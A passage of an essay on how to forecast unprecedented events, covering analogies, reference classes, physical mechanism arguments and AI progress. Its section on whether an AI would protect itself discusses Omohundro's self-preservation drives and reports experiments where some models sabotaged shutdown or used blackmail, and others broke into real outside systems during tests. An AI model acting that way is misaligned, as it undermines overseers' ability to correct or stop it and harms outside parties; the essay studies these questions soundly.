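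One reviewer of the essay objected that people misuse plenty of good words, and that asking them what they mean would be enough. Another kept using "outside view" for any reasoning from patterns instead of mechanisms, but agreed that the label made Hanson's growth model sound stronger than it was. This seems the most useful part of Kokotajlo's point. Flyvbjerg's method has a measured record, but that record doesn't support Hanson's model just because the two methods share a name.

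### An experiment with analogies

Even loose analogies can improve a forecast if people use them carefully. Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and gave experts three to six possible outcomes for each.

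Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the listed outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to the conflict each expert had rated most similar as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
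|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with one analogy | 38% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more | 56% |
| As above, and with direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and analogies 57%. Years of experience in conflict management did not help, nor did discussing the problem with colleagues. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. Only 25% of these forecasts were correct, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45% of the cases.

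The experiment was small (the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts), and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. It is also unclear why having several analogies helped, because accuracy fell to about 40% when Green and Armstrong combined all the analogies instead of using each expert's closest one. Perhaps the extra analogies were useful mainly as a sign that the expert knew the subject. The method also needs experts who can think of analogies. Strikes and takeovers happen often enough for experts to remember similar ones, but the method offers the least help with events that have the fewest analogies.

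### Choosing a class

A forecaster should decide which cases belong in the class before looking at how they turned out. Otherwise the forecaster can easily stop at the first comparison that gives the desired answer. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, they relied on the good record of Milford Haven, a port in Wales, and looked no further. Green and Armstrong cite critics who pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

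Hanson's reference class has a related weakness. It includes farming and industry because growth accelerated with them, and leaves out fire, writing and computers because growth did not. It may therefore help forecasters estimate how large the next acceleration would be, but not the chance that a particular invention will cause one. To estimate that chance, they would need to list all the inventions that once looked equally important, including those that changed little.

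The cases should also share the causes that matter for the outcome, which is Norton's demand for a supporting fact applied to comparisons. Road projects in many countries run over budget because planners are optimistic and politicians want approval. A forecaster who compares AI with farming needs a reason to think that the same thing drives growth in both. Hanson's suggestion about the size of the economy might supply one, though nobody has established it. Taw's class of failed prophecies lacks such a reason, unless the people who now expect advanced AI are making the same mistakes as the prophets.

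Finally, the forecast should not change much when the forecaster makes a slightly different but equally reasonable choice of past cases. Planners can check this by moving a few projects in or out of the class, or by comparing the results for light rail with those for all rail. If the recommended budget rises from £264 million to £270 million, the choice hardly matters. If it rises to £400 million, they need to find out why before they rely on either figure. Hanson's forecast changes far more than that, since counting early industry as a separate era raises the longest possible doubling time from 2.3 weeks to four years.

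## When has reasoning from physical mechanism predicted something never seen?

A forecaster who can find few similar cases may still know enough about causes to predict what will happen. Suppose the prince's scholars have learned that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius. Travellers tell them that a northern harbour cools to −1 degree in January, so they predict that it will freeze. But the harbour stays open because salt lowers the freezing point of seawater to nearly −2 degrees.

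The scholars' argument from mechanism has four parts: a law tested elsewhere (water freezes at zero), a description of the new conditions (the harbour is at −1), a derivation of the forecast from these two, and the assumption that nothing else affects the result, which can be called the completeness assumption. Only the completeness assumption failed here.

The completeness assumption usually fails first because it is the hardest part to check. The scholars could test the law on more samples of fresh water, send someone north with a thermometer, and ask a colleague to go over their reasoning. But the completeness assumption concerns everything they have not thought of, so they have no list of things to check. Testing the law more carefully might not reveal what they missed, since careful experimenters use pure water to keep other influences out.

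### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1820s astronomers found that Uranus, then the outermost known planet, did not move as Newton's law of gravity predicted. According to *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011), Alexis Bouvard suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Friedrich Bessel doubted the law and suggested that gravity might act differently on different bodies, but experiments ruled this out.

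Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams then independently worked backwards from the deviations to the orbit of a planet that could cause them. Le Verrier sent his result to the Berlin Observatory, where Johann Galle found Neptune on the night of 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted position. A random guess along the planets' path across the sky would come that close about once in 180 tries.

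Le Verrier later found a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 5,600 arcseconds a century, but Newton's law gives only 5,557. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the difference would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a dark object cross the Sun, and Le Verrier announced the discovery of Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced it existed, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012). In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

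Newton's law and the known planets could not account for the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, and both times Le Verrier kept the law and added a planet. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, explain why philosophers often discuss the two cases together. According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, a failed prediction shows that at least one premise is wrong, but not which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem could only advise scientists to use their "good sense". Le Verrier's choice was sensible both times. With hindsight, Mercury was the riskier case because it is the planet closest to the Sun, where gravity is strongest and Newton's law is least accurate.

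Physicists have since faced the same choice. In the early 1930s, a type of radioactive decay seemed to violate a conservation law. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the law, but Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, which experimenters detected in 1956. Astronomers now face the choice because the outer parts of galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter can explain. Most infer unseen "dark matter", while a few would rather change the law of gravity. Lahav and Massimi think it will be hard to tell who is right until someone detects dark matter directly.

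A prediction can also come true by luck. Percival Lowell inferred a planet beyond Neptune from small irregularities that seemed to remain in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto while searching for it. After Pluto's moon was discovered in 1978, astronomers could work out Pluto's mass, which was far too small to have disturbed Uranus. The irregularities came from a slightly wrong value for Neptune's mass.

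### The record of climate projections

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat on its way out. Physicists measured this absorption in laboratories long before anyone could detect its effect on the climate. Climate modellers use this absorption to calculate the forcing, the extra energy the planet gains, in watts per square metre. They then calculate how much the surface will warm in response.

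*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 against temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because the modeller misjudged future emissions, which depend on economies and governments. To test the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, using estimates of the forcing that occurred. These estimates include carbon dioxide, methane, the fine particles in polluted air and other influences.

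| What they compared | Consistent | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Adjusting for that difference (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the range of uncertainty.

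The correction is fair as a test of the physics, but a government in 1988 wanted to know how warm the world would get, and ten out of 17 is the relevant score for that. The correction also counted against some projections, including one from 1970 that matched the observed temperatures but failed once the forcing was taken into account. Like several others of that decade, it had two errors that partly cancelled out. It ignored the time oceans take to absorb heat, which made its projected warming too fast, and left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow.

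Even so, this is probably the best record of any argument from mechanism about a new situation. When modellers made the projections of the 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone extrapolating the trend would have got the direction wrong. Hausfather and colleagues included every early projection they found that met their stated criteria, whether or not it had turned out well. Their test of consistency is lenient, because projections pass easily when the comparison is very uncertain. But they also scored each projection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, and the average was 0.69.

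Global average temperature is one of the easier things to project. RealClimate's *Climate model projections compared to observations*, updated in 2021, also compares projections with other measurements, such as satellite readings from the middle of the atmosphere. More detailed models are not necessarily better. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not simply average the newest models, because some of them were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than other evidence supported.

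### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

The designers of the first nuclear weapon had to be right the first time, whereas climate modellers can compare their projections with the weather every year and correct them. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts how the physicist Edward Teller warned in 1942 that the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that this might release enough energy to make nitrogen in the surrounding air fuse too. Hans Bethe calculated that this was very unlikely, but he could not rule it out because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

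Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test but before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Burning can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. This comparison did not require them to predict exactly what an explosion would do to the air.

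Where the physicists had no measurements, they chose values that exaggerated the danger. The energy loss still exceeded the energy gain at every temperature they considered. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is 3, for instance, they could have underestimated fusion by up to a factor of three without changing the conclusion. Showing that the loss exceeds the gain is much easier than calculating the gain exactly. But the safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, so the argument was less reassuring about much larger bombs.

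The three physicists admitted that the completeness assumption might be wrong, since some "less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the fusion reactions. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the results mattered, so they had little reason to prefer a particular answer. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed, which widened the margin. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked instead what it would take to make a planet burn. They found that the Earth's oceans would need about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and even then only an explosion far beyond any real weapon could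 ignite them.

### How the collider acquired precedents

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva, critics feared it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists at CERN, which built the collider, first relied on theory. Ordinary gravity is too weak for the collider to make black holes. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space would allow it, but Stephen Hawking had shown that such tiny black holes should radiate away their energy and vanish almost at once.

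Nobody had ever observed Hawking radiation. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal study of the dispute, reports that two respected physicists wrote in 2004 that its existence "remains an open question". One of them later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Even so, CERN now needed a safety argument that did not depend on Hawking being right.

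*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, compares the collider with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly hit the atmosphere. Some of them collide with more energy than the collider can produce. About 250,000 of these strike the Earth every second, which makes more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. The collider's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions over their planned lifetime, so the Earth had already been through the equivalent of the whole experiment more than 100,000 times. A separate count, *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008), gives about 600,000 times, but both numbers are so large that the difference hardly matters.

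This calculation gave an unprecedented event a reference class. No machine had ever produced such collisions, but safety depended on the collisions, whatever produced them. The Earth has been through the equivalent of 100,000 programmes without disaster, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the risk from the whole programme at 3 in 100,000. The Sun, with about 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has been through the equivalent of a billion programmes, which lowers the limit to 3 in a billion. Astronomers also see that billions of other stars have survived, so the evidence does not come only from places where someone survived to report it.

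But the reference class was flawed because cosmic rays hit stationary particles, so any black hole they produced would fly off at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider smashes two beams together head-on, so a black hole produced there could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth's survival shows that fast black holes are harmless, if they exist, but slow ones might not be.

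Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, set out to close this gap. They assumed that Hawking was wrong and that the collider could produce stable black holes. Electrically charged ones would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if cosmic rays had made them, so the survival of both bodies already ruled out any danger from them. Only much denser objects could stop neutral ones, so Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, the small, dense remains of burnt-out stars. Cosmic rays would have made black holes in these too, which would have stayed there and grown.

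How fast the black holes would grow depends on the distance below which any extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would take longer to become dangerous than the Sun has left. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs at least a billion years old that astronomers can still see. At least one of these arguments applies at every possible distance, and both apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so correcting most errors in their estimates would strengthen the case for safety.

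The collider can also smash lead nuclei together, and some people feared that this might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same. The closest precedent was the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have been striking iron in the surface for billions of years. Iron is much lighter than lead, so physicists had to assume that the difference didn't matter. Experiments at an American collider later supported this assumption with the kind of fact that Norton asks for. Copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, produced particles in the same pattern as much heavier gold nuclei.

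The case is weaker because the reviewers were not independent. Five physicists wrote the 2008 review. Four of them worked at CERN, and one of those four, Mangano, also co-wrote the paper on white dwarfs. An argument also cannot show that the risk is smaller than the chance that the argument itself is wrong. The collider has run since 2010 without harm, but this adds little evidence because, by Giddings and Mangano's calculations, a dangerous black hole might need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

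### Two failures by omission

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) reports that the fallout was also far worse than they had predicted, and that some of it fell on inhabited islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the scientists had not realised how much one of the bomb's materials would contribute to the explosion.

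The designers of Castle Bravo understood the main reactions well enough to build a working bomb, but they wrongly treated one contribution as negligible. Repeating the calculation more carefully would have given the same answer, because it left that contribution out. The physicists who studied the ignition of the atmosphere could also have missed something, but they had exaggerated the dangers they knew about and needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another. The planners of Castle Bravo needed a fairly accurate estimate of the bomb's yield to decide how far away people should be.

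The second failure went in the opposite direction. In early 1991 the retreating Iraqi army set fire to about 600 of Kuwait's oil wells and other installations. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that the smoke might cool the Tibetan plateau by a couple of degrees. Discover (1992) explains that warm air rising over Tibet draws in the moist ocean air that brings the Asian monsoon, so even this much cooling might have stopped the rains and left hundreds of millions of people without a harvest. Other scientists used similar physics but expected any change in the monsoon to stay within its normal variation.

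Sagan's mechanism was real. Hobbs and Radke (1992), in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, flew through the smoke that spring and found that it absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf. But it probably had no significant effect on the world as a whole, for four reasons:

- The fires produced much less soot than expected, only about a twentieth of some worst-case predictions.
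- The smoke was paler than expected. About 30% of its mass was salt, which came from brine in the oil wells and scatters light instead of absorbing it.
- It never rose above six kilometres, while the stratosphere, where it could have spread around the world, began at about 13. Sunlight did heat the smoke and make it rise a little, as theory predicted, but stable layers of air held it down.
- The particles were good at forming cloud droplets, so rain removed them within days.

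The effect on the climate depends on all of these together. A forecaster who multiplies five estimates that might each be wrong by a factor of two could be wrong by a factor of 32.

The fires also gave scientists a partial test of nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would cool the planet. The models assumed that 3 to 10% of burning oil would turn into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured less than 1% in the combined smoke from the wells, and 1.6% and 2.8% above two pools of burning oil, which are more like the fires a war would cause. They concluded that the models might assume too much soot. However, the height that smoke reaches depends on the heat of the fires, so the low smoke over Kuwait does not show that smoke from burning cities would stay low.

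### What the successes have in common

All the successful arguments relied on laws that scientists had tested separately, but so did most of the failures. The physics of smoke and sunlight was sound in 1991, and Newton's law had an excellent record in 1859. A well-tested law is therefore necessary but not enough, especially if the new case lies outside the conditions in which the law was tested.

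Reasoning from mechanism is more likely to succeed when only a few causes matter. Neptune was the only unknown body with a large effect on Uranus, so Le Verrier and Adams could work out where it was from the deviations in Uranus's orbit alone. The climate has many interacting parts, but most of them average out over decades and across the whole planet, and the average temperature depends mainly on radiative forcing. How the smoke from Kuwait's oil fires behaved depended on the salt in the wells and the local weather, which nobody could have derived from general laws.

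The safety arguments also had wide margins. An error as large as the one that ruined the Castle Bravo forecast would hardly have affected the cosmic-ray argument, which had a margin of 100,000. But a margin protects only against errors in the factors the forecaster has included. The difference between fast and slow black holes could have undermined the cosmic-ray argument no matter how many collisions had occurred, and physicists had to address it separately.

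Independent checks are the best protection against omissions, because whatever one method leaves out may still affect the result of another. If Neptune had not existed, astronomers would have failed to find it with a telescope, even if every calculation had agreed that it was there. The survival of white dwarfs is evidence about any process that would destroy them, including ones that no physicist has thought of. Castle Bravo's designers had no comparable check on the yield before the test.

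These cases do not show how often mechanism arguments succeed. People remember Neptune because Galle found it, and Vulcan mostly because Einstein explained why nobody could find it. The two safety arguments add less evidence than they seem to, because if either had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record it. Hausfather and colleagues' collection is unusual because they chose the projections without regard to whether they proved accurate.

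Johnson's study, written before the collider reached full power, lists several things physicists hoped the machine would reveal, including the Higgs boson, dark matter particles, extra dimensions of space, and microscopic black holes that evaporate. All of them came from serious theoretical work. Experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have not found any of the others.

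## Does reasoning from mechanism work for societies and AI systems?

Intervening in a society can change how it works, whereas a planet obeys the same laws whatever people do. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Nearly everyone gained at first, including labourers who owned little land. But landowners now had to clear the first crop quickly to plant the second, so they preferred renting combine harvesters to hiring labourers. Wages suffered, and wealthy farmers had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the harvest bonuses that had once secured them workers. Even a perfect understanding of how the village worked before the project could therefore have led to a wrong forecast of its effects.

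In physics, the weakest part of a mechanism argument is usually the completeness assumption, that nothing else affects the result. In a society, the causal law can fail too. The law that landowners hire labourers at harvest, for example, held only while hiring was the better choice. People also respond to the outcome, such as by growing more food when it becomes expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything they might do. AI systems raise similar problems because developers keep changing them and only partly understand how they work.

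### The extrapolator's circle

Steel describes a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism carries over from a studied case to a new one, researchers must know that the new case works in the same way. But if they knew that much about the new case, they could make the forecast without the studied one.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that grows in mouldy food. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers could not ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble. People who had eaten it did get more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Steel proposes comparing only the stages where the species are likely to differ, preferably late ones, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there. Mice were very good at neutralising the poison's harmful products,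 while rats and humans were not. Human cells in a dish also suffered the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide without tracing the whole process in people.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that this worked partly because people had already eaten aflatoxin, so there were effects to examine. A new policy has no effects to examine yet. Suppose that free insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and officials want to know whether they would do the same in another where nobody has ever had one. People there might use them as fishing nets. Statistics from the second country can't show whether they would, because nobody there has had a net to use. The officials could find out by handing some out, but then they would be observing the policy's effects instead of forecasting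 them.

Khosrowi suggests testing the parts that already exist. Researchers could try the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. The answers may be unreliable, but they are better than assuming that the two countries are alike. An unprecedented event always poses the same problem as the bed nets, and how far a forecaster can escape the circle depends on how many of the event's parts already exist.

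### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's metals

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that the world's death rate would rise substantially. Far fewer people starved, and the death rate fell. In the 2010s famines killed about 1.1 million people, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile assessment of Ehrlich's legacy.

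Ehrlich was right that people need food, that their numbers were growing by about 2% a year, and that good farmland was limited. Many animal populations do collapse when they outgrow their food supply. But farmers can change how much food an acre produces. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. They were already planting them when Ehrlich's book came out, so he could have allowed for the possibility that the varieties would spread without having to foresee an invention. Instead, he explicitly ruled out that any emergency programme could succeed.

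The economist Julian Simon thought such responses were the most important part of the mechanism. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. Simon expected these responses to eventually make the resource cheaper than it was before the shortage.

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bet that $1,000 worth of them would cost more in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Their prices fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

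Many people took this as proof that Simon was right about scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the time. The 1980s were among his 15 worst of the 99 periods, and 1998 to 2008 was his best. But the periods overlap heavily, so the 99 results contain only about as much information as 11 separate decades, which makes the 61.6% weak evidence that Ehrlich was right.

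Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, defended Simon by measuring each price in the hours a manual worker would need to work to pay it. By that measure Simon wins 54.2% of the bets, or 69.9% if years when the United States was at war are left out. From 1900 to 2019, the working time needed to buy the metals fell by 87%. But the original bet did not measure prices this way, and wages rise for many reasons unrelated to metals. Leaving out wars is also questionable, since a forecaster cannot know when they will happen. The original contract did have a war clause, but it applied only if the country was at war on one day in 1990.

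The result also depends on the length of the bet. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a single bet that started in 1900. This is compatible with Ehrlich winning most of the ten-year bets, because prices can rise in most decades and lose all their gains in a few steep falls. Simon's mechanism concerned the long run, and he admitted that he could lose over ten years. His win is therefore weak evidence about whether he was right, and even weaker evidence about famine, where Ehrlich's predictions had already failed before the bet began.

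### Why population was easier to forecast

Demographers working on the same subject did much better. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compares this with a later estimate of 6.06 billion, which makes the projection 3.6% too high after 42 years. The UN's worst projection for 2000, made in 1968, the year of Ehrlich's book, was 7% too high.

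These errors are small partly because population is easy to forecast. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968. Anyone who assumed the population would keep growing by 2% a year would have predicted 6.6 billion for 2000, only about 9% too high.

Demographers also have a good mechanism. They divide the population by age, move each group forward in time, subtract the expected deaths, and add births and migrants. Everyone who would be over 32 in 2000 was already alive in 1968, so much of the 2000 population was already fixed. Most of the error was in the age groups whose size was less fixed in advance. In Europe and North America, 15-year projections put the number of children under five 12% too high and the number of people over 80 12% too low. Projections for single countries also had larger errors, averaging 17% at 30 years ahead, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors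 partly cancelled out in the world total.

The demographers' mechanism also involved people who could change their behaviour, and many did. Birth rates in several countries fell faster than expected, which is a major reason all the projections for 2000 were too high. But a fall in births takes decades to have much effect on the total population, whereas a better variety of wheat can change a harvest within a few years. Ehrlich was roughly right about population growth, but he wrongly treated the food supply as if it changed just as slowly.

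Demographers lose this advantage when they look further ahead, because most of the people they are counting have not been born. In 2019 the UN projected a population of 10.9 billion in 2100, and still rising. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s, as Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) reports.

### Dreyfus against the specialists

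The founders of AI research also reasoned from a mechanism they only partly understood, the human mind. In 1955, four leading researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. They assumed that every feature of intelligence could, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest they were confident because computers could already do calculations that only very skilled people could manage, so it was natural to think that understanding an ordinary sentence would be easier.

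The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He had no background in computing. He argued that people rely on context to understand ambiguous sentences and on unconscious processes to recognise objects, and that the programs of the time had nothing comparable. He also noticed that early successes had repeatedly led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and that good chess programs were still a long way off. Both predictions were correct, and Armstrong and his co-authors think he made them for the right reasons.

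A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 2*, a forum version of the analysis by Armstrong and his colleagues, objected that Dreyfus always said no. A forecaster who does that will be right whenever progress is slow. A co-author replied that Dreyfus had also explained correctly why the programs would fail, which takes more than always saying no. This is a good reply, but a correct explanation is easier to recognise afterwards. Armstrong and his colleagues admit that people in 1965 had reasonable grounds for ignoring Dreyfus and that most predictions by outsiders are wrong.

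Dreyfus then went too far by concluding that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to consider non-digital machines. His evidence was about programs that followed rules written by people. He could extend it to all digital computers only by assuming that nobody would find a different way to program them. Researchers later trained computers on large amounts of text instead of writing the rules themselves, and the resulting systems handle ambiguous language well. Like Ehrlich, Dreyfus correctly identified an obstacle but underestimated how people would respond to it.

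### Would an AI system protect itself?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a forecast about machines that did not yet exist. He imagined a very capable chess computer whose only goal is to play well. It cannot play if someone switches it off, it will play worse if someone changes its goal, and it could find better moves with more computing power. It therefore has reasons to avoid being switched off, to protect its goal, and to get more computing power, even if nobody gives it a survival instinct.

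The argument has four premises:

- The system has a goal and chooses actions by how much it expects them to serve that goal.
- It understands its own situation well enough to know that a shutdown would end its efforts.
- Staying in operation, keeping the same goal and gaining resources help with almost any goal.
- Nothing else that the system values outweighs these advantages.

Omohundro also had to explain why a system that did not pursue a goal consistently at first would come to do so. Suppose that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps, a trader can leave it with the item it started with and three dollars less. Omohundro thought that a system would try to remove such weaknesses by making its preferences consistent.

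Armstrong and colleagues reply that a theoretical weakness may do very little harm in practice. People have inconsistent preferences, and salespeople sometimes exploit them, but few people lose money to the same trick repeatedly. A system might also decide that rebuilding its own preferences was too dangerous, because it could lose something it valued. Humans are also a problem for the argument, because many of them turn down power and money even though they understand death and have goals.

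They consider it nearly certain that an AI system *could* develop these drives. The claim that most systems *would* develop them needs further assumptions, for example that the systems have fairly simple goals and will sacrifice everything else to them. The argument is therefore better as a warning than as a statement of what must happen. They compare the argument to supply and demand curves in economics, which are useful even though no real buyer behaves exactly as the theory assumes. Engineers can ask how their own system differs from Omohundro's simplified one and whether the difference makes it safer.

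Perhaps the strongest philosophical criticism concerns the words "almost any goal". In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow found some tendencies, such as keeping its present desires and choosing actions that leave more options open later, but no general tendency to gain resources or stay in existence. Gallow concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

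One reply is that developers don't choose goals at random. They train systems to finish long tasks, and a system that has been switched off cannot finish anything. This makes the third premise more plausible for real systems than for Gallow's, whose goals are random. However, developers can also train a system to accept being switched off, which would undermine the fourth premise if the training works. Finding out whether it works requires experiments.

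Experiments so far support the weaker claim. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave AI models invented tasks that a shutdown or replacement would interrupt. Some models sabotaged the shutdown or resorted to blackmail, while others complied. Changing the instructions made a large difference to how they behaved. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during four security tests after being told they were in a simulation. The company judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

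These results show that systems can take harmful steps because the steps help with a task, which is the core of Omohundro's mechanism. They don't show that a system must do so, and some models may have been imitating stories about machines that resist shutdown. The extrapolator's circle applies here too. Researchers can only test the systems they have, and they would need to know a lot about how a more capable system works to know whether it will behave the same way.

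### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, the statistician behind the Good-Turing estimate, made the best-known mechanism argument about the speed of AI progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

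If the first machine is possible, it could probably improve on its own design. It is much less clear that the improvements would come faster and faster. That depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much improvement a given amount of research produces. Better machines do research faster, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last because researchers have already used the easier ideas.

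Suppose that each doubling of AI ability doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. What happens next depends on how much more research each doubling needs than the one before:

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
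| Three times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

In the first row, progress accelerates so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which means some physical limit would have to intervene. In the last row, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. Good's argument requires the outcome in the first row, but his premises don't rule out the others.

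Records from other technologies offer some guidance. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings of chip density, each doubling therefore needed roughly 15% more research than the last. If AI research had similar returns, and doubling a system's ability doubled the speed of research, progress would accelerate, since acceleration would stop only if each doubling needed 100% more research. But both assumptions are uncertain. Some of the work, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish, may not speed up at all. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast.

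Recent evidence comes mainly from the companies, and it is hard to interpret. In October 2026, METR estimated a large speed-up at Anthropic, but the estimate was very uncertain. Google DeepMind reported that month that its progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment.

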